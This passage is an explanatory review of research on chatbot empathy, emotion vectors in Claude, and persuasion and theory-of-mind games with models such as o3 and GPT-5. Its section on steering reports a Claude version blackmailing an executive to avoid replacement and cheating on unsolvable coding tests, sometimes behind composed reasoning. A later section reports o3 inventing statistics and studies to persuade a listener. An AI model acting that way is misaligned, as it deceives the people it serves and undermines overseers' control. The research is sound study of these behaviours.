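The results for individual rating questions are more informative than the medians. Agreement between Gemini and the experts was highest, at 0.86, on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which usually means asking questions. It was lowest, at 0.17, on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Agreement between pairs of experts on dismissal ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Questions are easy to see in a transcript, but dismissal has no fixed wording. In one conversation, the supporter said that we all wish things were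 different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has, although a remark that generalises a difficulty normally counts as validation in Gueorguieva and colleagues' scheme.

The good overall result is therefore consistent with a model that has learned the visible signs of empathy but is weaker when a judgement depends on how words would affect the recipient. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, similarly attributes the models' success to exposure to many attempts to make people feel heard, from which they learned "the grammar and idioms of empathic expression".

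Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received some of the replies. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, the recipients' ratings agreed with the crowd's at 0.33 and with the experts' at only 0.11. The researchers caution that recipients and laypeople may both simply be generous raters. Still, a model's agreement with the experts does not show that it can tell how a recipient felt.

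### Longer conversations and real recipients

The experiments with GPT-4 asked outside raters to judge single replies. Such ratings can't show whether a reply would have helped the person who wrote the message, or whether the system could have responded well to what that person said next. Ovsyannikova and colleagues list both the outside raters and the brief exchanges among their limitations. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Inzlicht adds that chatbots may offer useful surface-level compassion but not the deeper care that addresses the root cause of a mental health disorder.

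A template is most likely to fail when the situation changes. Suppose Priya's third message says she is about to post her sister's medical records online. Validation was right for her first message but would be dangerous now. Groh warns of such over-validation, in which a model treats feelings as facts and encourages harmful conclusions.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked for the ten tactics in 322 emotional-support conversations with chatbots and 50 between people. The probability that a chatbot repeated a tactic in its next turn was between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.27 for people. Users also tended to be less willing to come back after conversations with more repetition, though the correlation was modest (−0.29).

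Length probably explains part of the difference. According to Kumar and colleagues' figures, the human conversations averaged about 30 words a turn. Some of the chatbot conversations came from the *SENSE-7* (2025) collection, where chatbot replies averaged 1,369 characters, or well over 200 words. A reply that long has room for several tactics, so more of them will recur by chance. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, were also old. Still, the previous turn influenced a chatbot's choice of tactics much more than a person's, and a supporter who was following someone's changing state would have reason to vary their tactics.

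Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models, rewarding them for empathic quality and for using a different mix of tactics from the turn before. Repetition fell by 26 percent in the larger model, and empathy scores assigned by another language model rose by an average of 25 percent across the two. Training can evidently reduce the repetition. But the reward for variety depends only on the tactic labels, so a model could earn it by changing tactics whether or not the person's needs had changed.

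*SENSE-7* also contains users' own ratings of each turn in 695 conversations. The users considered empathy relevant in only 46 percent of the turns. Supporting someone through a long conversation partly means knowing when to stop consoling and answer the question, and experiments that ask for one empathic reply to one sad story do not test this.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied people who received support for their own experiences. Participants recalled something emotional from the past month and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people.

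Those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human and got the AI did not rate it as significantly more empathic, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model's empathy scores for the AI's side of the conversations showed no difference between the two groups. Equally empathic replies thus got different ratings depending on what the recipient had wanted, so a high rating partly reflects the recipient's preference. The human partners were other study participants with no special training.

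Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the models' predictable cadence after several conversations, but it may not put them off. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 32 to 43 percent. It hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. However, the final sample included only 981 of the 2,539 people who had enrolled, and anyone who got tired of the replies may be among those missing.

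## Emotion concepts inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read and wrote, whereas people who rate a consoling reply see only its text. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They expected the model to represent emotions because doing so helps it predict text. They found such representations, and altering them changed the model's choices and replies.

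### Making an emotion vector

A language model computes in successive stages, called layers, and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers. Emotion vectors are directions in this activity, and Sofroniew and colleagues made theirs in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
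3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which it varied (enough to account for half the variation), and removed those directions from every vector.

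The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The last step removes differences that also occur in text without emotion. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers and there were only two emotions:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity over the stories | (8, 5) | (2, 3) |
| After subtracting the overall average, (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
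| After removing the neutral direction | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |

In this example, the second number also varies in neutral dialogues, perhaps because it rises with sentence length, so the last step sets it to zero. A new message with activity (3, 9) then lies two units further in the sad direction than the average of (5, 4), and its high second number has no effect on the result.

The real vectors are arranged sensibly, with fear close to anxiety and joy pointing away from sadness. The main dimension along which they differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because they expected simple word statistics to show a similar structure.

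### Meaning or vocabulary

To test whether the vectors respond to more than emotional words, the team wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of 14 years died that morning, and the user doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. In another, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Just before the model replied, the active vectors were generally those for the intended emotions. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, which fits a model about to write a kind reply.

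This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a text can avoid the word "grief" and still be full of words that people use when they write about grief. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well such words alone identify a story's emotion. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and averaged them over each story. This method ignores word order and involves no language model. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. The averages picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Information about which words tend to appear near each other is therefore enough to identify the unnamed emotion in many stories.

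The painkiller prompts are better evidence. The team told the model that the user had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose towards life-threatening levels. In a second version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

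An average of word vectors could not produce this pattern. Replacing "1000" with "8000" moves the average by the same amount regardless of the other words in the sentence, so it would signal as much extra danger for a walk of 8,000 steps as for 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller. The model has to combine the number with the drug. It may have learned to do this from many texts about overdoses, without any general grasp of medicine. But an overdose and a burglar at the door both activate the vectors for fear, although descriptions of them share few words. Barenholtz accepts that his method can't test the dose prompts, and thinks that they and the steering experiments are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

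Some of these results also hold for a much smaller model. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. His summary, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports success on 9 of the 12 messages with unnamed emotions. It also reports success on 19 of 24 checks in one test that varied a number and 20 of 24 in another.

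### Steering the model's choices

A vector could track emotion without affecting anything the model does. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activity and seeing how its output changes:

new activity = old activity + strength × vector

Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583.

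These scores correlated with how active the emotion vectors were while the model read about each activity (0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile"). The researchers then split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector whenever the model read about one in the first half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now be chosen 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested this way, those that had correlated more positively with preference beforehand tended to raise the scores more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

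This shows that the model's choices depend on activity in these directions, but not that the model consults something like a mood. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model reads "format data into tables" may work much like inserting an unpleasant adjective into the description. Hong's steering result is another reason for caution, because his correlation was even stronger, at 0.962, but had the opposite sign. Adding vectors associated with preferred activities apparently made an activity less popular. Llama's choices evidently depend on these directions too, but not in the way one would expect from the Anthropic study.

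Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 percent. In programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70 percent of the time with it strongly added.

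In one of those programming tasks, adding the vector led the model to cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. This is good evidence that the representation covers more than style, because a vector that stored only desperate-sounding vocabulary should have made the prose sound desperate.

The experiment most relevant to compassion used the "loving" vector. A user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were scared to paint. Without the vector, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. With the vector added, it called the paintings a profound gift and asked what the user would love to paint next. This reply was warmer but probably worse for the user. A representation of warmth affects how kind a reply sounds, but a good reply also depends on correctly identifying the user's problem.

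### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments do not test whether it does.

They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. In conversations where the user's emotion differed from that of a suitable reply, activity at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with activity just before the reply (0.11). Activity just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87). The model has separate directions for the other speaker's emotions. So if the bereaved woman writes that she keeps picking up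 the phone to call her father, the "loving" vector may reflect how the model is about to answer her. Her sadness would have to show up on her own words or in the directions for the other speaker.

The researchers tried to find a direction that follows a character's mood even when the conversation is about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. The classifier did far better than chance on similar dialogues. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signal had little discernible emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

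The model can still recover an emotion from earlier in the text. In a test with sentences about two people in different moods, the vector for a person's emotion became active again when the text referred back to that person. Transformers can do this because each new token can draw on information stored at earlier ones. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also reports that the emotion in a user's message remains detectable for hundreds of tokens of the reply. This is compatible with the Anthropic result, since information can remain available without any single vector staying active.

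In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "functional". They argue that an emotion does more than affect what someone says. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the study shows no such reorganisation in Claude. They add that a given emotion produces variable patterns in human brains, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly says that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

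Goldenberg and Gross's criticism of the name is reasonable, but they agree that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts, which is the finding that matters here. A novelist can write a frightened character without being afraid, but probably needs some idea of what fear is.

The findings best support the second of the four grades of understanding, tracking a hidden state. Different situations move the same internal variable, which depends on context and affects what the model does next. The model seems to look the emotion up again when it becomes relevant, rather than keeping the variable high for as long as Ben is angry.

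The findings don't establish the third grade, a causal model of emotion. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, steering shows only that a representation has effects inside Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's internal activity and recorded its behaviour. To test for a causal model, they would have needed to change something about a person's situation and check whether Claude correctly predicted how that person's feelings would change.

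### Used or needed

Steering shows that a model uses a representation, but showing that the model needs it requires removing it, which researchers call ablation. Similarly, if someone secretly alters the map in a driver's satnav and the driver ends up in the wrong town, we learn that the driver was using the satnav. To learn whether the driver needed it, we would have to take it away and see whether the driver still got home.

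Subtracting a vector may look like removal, but it isn't. The table continues the two-number example:

| | Happy story | Sad story |
|---|---|---|
| Original activity | (8, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Steered two units away from "sad" | (10, 5) | (4, 3) |
| With the happy–sad direction removed | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |

Steering moves both stories by the same amount, so later layers can still distinguish them by the first number as easily as before. Removal gives both stories the same first number, but a later layer could still use the second number, which differs. A model may therefore keep some information about an emotion after researchers have removed its vector.

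The main experiments in the Anthropic study added and subtracted vectors but did not remove them. Blackmail fell to zero when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector. This showed that pushing the model away from desperation prevents blackmail, but not that blackmail requires a representation of desperation.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a removal test on a behaviour unrelated to emotion. Adding a certain direction was enough to make a model's replies derail. The researchers then removed that direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore what was removed earlier. In two rounds of 50 trials, derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead changed the wording of most replies but hardly changed how many derailed. The direction therefore had a large effect, but some replies derailed without it.

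The closest test to this one for emotion is in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They told a small Llama model to reply in a given emotion, such as anger, and switched off the units that contributed most to the direction for that emotion. Switching off two to four units per layer sharply reduced activity in that direction, while switching off random units had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the units are necessary for the model's representation of emotion. But they had chosen the units because they pushed activity in that direction, so a drop was almost guaranteed. They did not report whether the replies expressed the emotion any less, so the test does not show whether the model needs these units to express it.

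Other experiments by Wang and colleagues show that steering doesn't always work, either. Adding emotion vectors made the Llama model write in the intended emotion 91 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, it worked for happiness and surprise but less than 5 percent of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Qwen could still write in these emotions, since asking it for an emotion worked at least 84 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist steering toward negative emotions.

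In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models, then measured how well the models could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. They did not test the models' writing.

| Model and texts | Accuracy before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, tweets | 87.2% | 77.8% |
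| 3 billion parameters, tweets | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, film reviews | 91.0% | 86.8% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the models kept most of their ability. Disturbing the activity in any direction caused part of the loss. Khan and colleagues compared emotional and random directions using disturbances of equal size. Removing the emotional directions lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random ones did. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and could have been due to chance.

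These results suggest that a model can judge the tone of a text fairly well without its main emotion directions, but they don't show that it can do so without representing emotion at all. Khan and colleagues removed the directions at a single layer, so later layers may have rebuilt them, and other directions may carry the same information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) switched off units in different layers and also concluded, in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, that models process emotional information in complex ways across many layers. The effects can be more specific in models that process speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) found that switching off the units for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. But a model could need a representation to recognise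 an emotion without needing it to express that emotion.

None of these studies removed emotion representations and then asked people whether the model could still write a compassionate reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), which traced emotional representations from users' messages into a model's responses, listed ablation as possible future work. A good test would remove the emotion directions at every layer while the model answers people like the bereaved woman, and have raters compare the replies with ones the model writes when random directions of the same size are removed. It should include her later message about the beatings and her relief, because the model might still sound compassionate in reply to her first message by using a template. If the replies to the second message got much worse while the model's grammar and factual answers stayed intact, that would be strong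 evidence that this model needs those representations to console people well.

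## A persuasion game that tests whether the persuader models its listener

Studies of consolation depend mostly on ratings, but persuasion has a clearer outcome because the listener either changes a choice or doesn't. Researchers can also decide in advance what the listener knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that uses both features. In its hardest version, a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the listener knows and wants. The persuaders were human volunteers and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers.

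### Predicting a mind and changing one

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. The classic test is a story about Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it when she returns. Anyone who understands that she has a false belief will say the basket. Language models can answer written versions of this question correctly, although early models often failed when researchers changed small details. But the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", which doesn't mention beliefs, also gives the right answer.

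Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that rules of this kind stop working when the aim is to change what someone does. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck that he wrongly believes is in the north car park, and his friend Grace wants him to find it in the south one. She knows that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so his using it suggests he is going there. But sending him through that door wouldn't help, because he would turn round and walk north. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck and realise where it is.

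Moore and colleagues use the term associative theory of mind for predicting behaviour from cues. A system with only this might have learned that people who text back "Fine" often turn down the next invitation. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behaviour, as in explaining that Ben turns down dinner because he believes Ana will cancel again. Planning theory of mind means using a causal model during an interaction to work out how to change what the other person believes or does. For example, Ana might forward the restaurant's confirmation to weaken Ben's belief that she will cancel. Wu, Schulz and Saxe point out in *How to Change a Mind* that, on a causal account, action depends on desires as well as beliefs, so the confirmation will achieve nothing if Ben no longer wants to see her.

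Ho and colleagues don't think people always plan like this. They think habit plausibly accounts for a large part of how people influence one another. For example, Grace may use a phrase simply because Harold has smiled at it before.

### Why ordinary persuasion studies leave the question open

Language models have changed people's views on conspiracy theories, purchases and charitable donations, and large trials have measured their effect on political opinions. Moore and colleagues argue that such results can't show whether the model considered its listener, because it may have used a familiar argument, a rhetorical technique, or a fact new to the listener. A charity's leaflet, like the sympathy card, can work without any model of its reader.

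To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to control what the persuader knows about the listener and make success depend on that knowledge. They also need many different listeners, so that no single speech persuades them all. The theorem about agents had a similar condition, since an agent that reaches only one goal may carry very little information about its world.

### How the game works

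The persuader tries to get the listener to choose a particular proposal out of three. In one scenario the proposals are AI policies, and each may raise, lower or not change safety, public trust and the speed of development. The persuader knows all nine effects, three for each proposal, and the listener knows five.

In the constructed example in the table, the persuader wants A, and the listener values speed, safety and trust at +1 each. Question marks indicate the effects that the listener doesn't know.

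| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (?) | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 (?) | 0 | +1 (?) | +2 |
| C | 0 | −1 (?) | +1 | 0 |

The listener counts an unknown effect as zero and chooses the proposal with the highest total. If proposals tie, the programmed listener in the first experiment keeps its earlier favourite.

| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Choice |
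|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | +1 | C |
| Only that A raises speed | +1 | 0 | +1 | C (tie) |
| Only that C lowers safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
| Both of these facts | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | +1 | +2 | 0 | B |

The persuader can therefore lose by saying too little or too much. The right message also depends on the listener's values. If this listener disliked speed, telling them that A increases it would lower A's total to −1.

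In the revealed condition, the persuader sees the listener's values and what the listener already knows, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither and has to ask. Moore and colleagues generated thousands of games with this structure by computer and drew 100 at random, so the values and the missing facts varied from game to game.

Stating facts at random seldom works. Of the nine facts, the persuader has to reveal two and avoid another two, while the other five do no harm. If the persuader states n facts at random, possibly repeating some,

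chance of winning = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that no harmful one does. The result peaks at 7.5 percent with six facts.

### Experiment 1: a rational bot

The first listener was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest total. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and flattery and urgency had no effect on it. The human results come from 124 people who played the same game in an earlier study, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* Each condition had about 200 games.

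| Persuader | Listener's mind | Games won | Questions per game | Facts stated per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People | Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3 | Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People | Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When the listener's mind was hidden, o3 did about as well as a persuader choosing facts at random. By the formula, stating five random facts would win 7.4 percent of games. Stating two or three, roughly as many as people did, would win only 2 to 5 percent. People won 29 percent, so they must often have picked their facts to suit the listener.

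o3 did ask questions, but sometimes too late to use the answers. In one published game, it began by telling the bot that proposal A would speed up AI development and raise public trust. Only in its fourth message did it ask whether the bot liked those things, and the bot disliked both. o3 then insisted that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects, although nothing in the game supported this, and it lost. A person who won in the hidden condition asked what the bot was choosing and what it liked before revealing anything.

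The 2025 study found the same pattern in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, which won 78 percent of revealed games but only about 18 percent of hidden ones. The model stated 2.3 facts in its first message, while people stated 0.5. People's success rate in the hidden condition rose from zero after one message to 20 percent after three and 29 percent after eight, but the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

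People also did poorly at the game. They lost 71 percent of hidden games, though some won every game they played and others never won. Being shown what the listener knew and wanted did not help them, so something else must have held them back. Moore and colleagues note that players must track up to 17 pieces of information, and suspect that many people did not fully take in the instructions. To win, a player has to find out what the listener knows and wants, then work out which facts will change the listener's choice. o3 was much worse than people at the first step but much better at the second.

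### Experiments 2 and 3: human listeners

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place as listeners. The researchers gave each listener a set of values to act on and paid a dollar for each game in which the listener chose the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, listeners acted on their own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the listener cared about.

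| Listeners | Listener's mind | o3 won (games) | People won (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| Assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| Own opinions | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| Own opinions | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

o3's lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. In the hidden ones, the results show that it had lost the large disadvantage it had against the bot, but not that it was better than people.

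The samples are small because the researchers excluded many games. Of the 413 games in the second experiment, 47 were incomplete, and the researchers dropped another 182 because the listener's first choice was not the best one by the assigned values. Those 182 were half of the completed games, which suggests that many listeners probably misunderstood the task or ignored their role. In the third experiment, the researchers dropped 224 of 422 games for a similar reason, though the survey may have measured those listeners' preferences inaccurately. Listeners made this first choice before the persuader said anything, so the persuaders could not have caused the exclusions. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still led in all four conditions.

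o3 hardly asked anything in these games. With assigned values and hidden minds, it asked 0.4 questions per game and stated 4.4 facts, while people asked 1.6 questions and stated 1.9 facts. It asked more, 2.2 per game, when it could already see what the listener knew and wanted, so most of its questions there can't have been attempts to learn something it needed.

To find out what had persuaded the listeners, Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden condition with assigned values, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 percent of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human persuaders, like o3, were therefore persuading listeners in ways that would not have worked on the bot.

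Poor choices by the listeners don't explain this. They made the bot's choice in 61 percent of games, an equally good one in 20 percent, and one that was better for them in 19 percent. Ties explain part of the difference. In the constructed example, a listener who hears only that A raises speed scores A and C equally, at +1. The bot stays with C, but a person may switch to A because the persuader seems to want it and switching leaves them no worse off. One fact is then enough to persuade them, and the persuader doesn't need to know the listener's view of C.

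o3 also made up supporting details. In a game about school lunches, it knew only whether each proposal would raise, lower or leave unchanged the cost, the choice of meals and animal welfare. It told the listener that the extra options in a rival proposal would cause 15 to 20 percent food waste, and mentioned studies showing that too much choice leads children to throw food away. The listener wrote "I'm beginning to change my mind" and later agreed.

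Moore and colleagues' statistical analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 may have won by supplying so much information. When they controlled for the type of persuader, stating more facts made no detectable difference, and in the second experiment longer messages went with fewer wins. However, o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of other differences between o3 and people.

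### Other explanations for o3's failure against the bot

Moore and colleagues interpret the first experiment as a sign that people have a causal theory of mind and o3 has an associative one. They acknowledge that the results do not establish this, and they list other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that o3 plans poorly over several steps, whether or not another mind is involved. In the 2025 study, o1-preview won about 20 percent of its hidden games by default. It won 60 percent after seeing one perfectly played game. When the rules made it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on every turn, it won 80 percent, about the same as when it could see the listener's mind. The 60 and 80 percent figures each come from only 20 games, so the true rate behind the 80 percent could be from about 58 to 92 percent. Even so, the improvement is too large to be chance. o1-preview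 could evidently ask the right questions and use the answers, but it did not do so by default.

The researchers reply that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind, because it requires an accurate idea of the listener. That is a fair point about how well o1-preview used theory of mind, but it isn't a good reason to say the model lacked the ability. A salesman may understand customers well and still talk too long before asking what they want. But a hint that it might ask about the listener's preferences led o1-preview to ask more without improving its results, so forgetting to ask can't be the whole explanation. In some versions of the game, some models that don't reason at length asked about everything and still won no more often, so they seem to have been unable to use the answers. The researchers did not report these variations for o3.

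Another explanation is that the bot was an unnatural conversation partner. People usually volunteer what they want, for example by saying "safety matters most to me", and language models learn from text in which they do so. The bot doesn't volunteer what it wants, which could explain much of o3's recovery with human listeners. Moore and colleagues answer that if o3 had used what listeners volunteered to choose the right facts, the same conversations should have persuaded the bot too, but almost none of them would have.

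That answer is weaker than it looks because a conversation with a person can stop as soon as the person agrees, so the persuader has no reason to continue until the bot would have agreed too. Human persuaders also scored 2 percent on this measure, although people had won 29 percent of games when they played the bot. A low score therefore shows only that a persuader didn't need to tailor the facts, and the persuader may still have been able to.

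Errors in the software are a less likely explanation. The bot relied on another model, GPT-4o, to recognise questions and facts in the persuader's messages. A researcher checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o missed facts in 8 of the 34 messages that contained them, and questions in 3 of 17. Such errors would have made every persuader lose some games. But o3 won 65 percent of revealed games with the same software, so errors on this scale are unlikely to explain its 6 percent win rate in hidden games.

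o3 might also have had trouble keeping track of who knew what. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this in newer models with a coordination game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a chemist, and the words are "flour", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". The best choice depends on what each player knows:

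- If both know the other's profession, they should pick "mixture", which suits them both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should pick "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, they should pick "house", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, got the first two situations right nearly every time. It struggled with the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Weaker models often acted as if their partner had the same information they did. The game used only ten word lists, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have made the intended answers easier for it to find. Still, the result suggests that the best models of 2026 can distinguish one person's knowledge from another's when the prompt says who knows what, though the game does not test whether they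 would think to ask for that information.

### Inducing beliefs by moving people and objects

Published in June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues' *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* is the strongest evidence against the claim that language models can't plan changes to other people's beliefs. The researchers gave models a set of rooms, people and objects, and a description of what someone should end up believing. In one of their examples, Olivia has to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in reception. A solution has three steps:

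1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

Other tasks required a belief about someone else's belief, or combined up to three such goals. The study had 600 tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a hotel. GPT-5 (August 2025) succeeded at about 80 percent and was the only one of the six models to beat the human participants. The table separates tasks that involved a false belief from tasks that involved only true ones. The percentages for true beliefs are recalculated from Slater and colleagues' published statistics.

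| | 440 false-belief tasks | 160 true-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 88% |

The two Haiku models, both from 2024, did well on true beliefs but succeeded at just one false-belief task between them. True-belief tasks are evidently a poor test of theory of mind. To make Olivia correctly believe that the laptop is in the break room, a system only has to put her and the laptop there, which it can do without distinguishing what she believes from what is true. GPT-5's lead over people comes entirely from the false-belief tasks, which do require that distinction.

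The comparison with people has limits. The 40 participants were ordinary online volunteers who had passed two simple practice tasks. They dragged pictures around a screen, while the models used text, because people had done unexpectedly badly with a similar text version. Slater and colleagues also caution that models may have used shortcuts. The three steps for Olivia (show her something, send her away and change it) would work for many simple goals. But a fixed routine is less useful when several people have to see different things in the right order, and GPT-5 still succeeded at 60 to 70 percent of false-belief tasks that combined three goals.

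Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on verbal associations, because their results varied more between settings than people's did. GPT-5's success rates in the five settings had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. But with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points, so this is weak evidence.

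GPT-5 also failed some questions about beliefs that it could bring about. For each task, the researchers wrote a story in which the goal came true and asked the model who believed what. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 achieved the goal by acting but got at least one question wrong. In 62, it answered every question correctly but did not achieve the goal. As with Claude's work on compilers, the ability to produce a result and the ability to describe it correctly did not always occur together.

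### Whether persuasion needs a model of the listener

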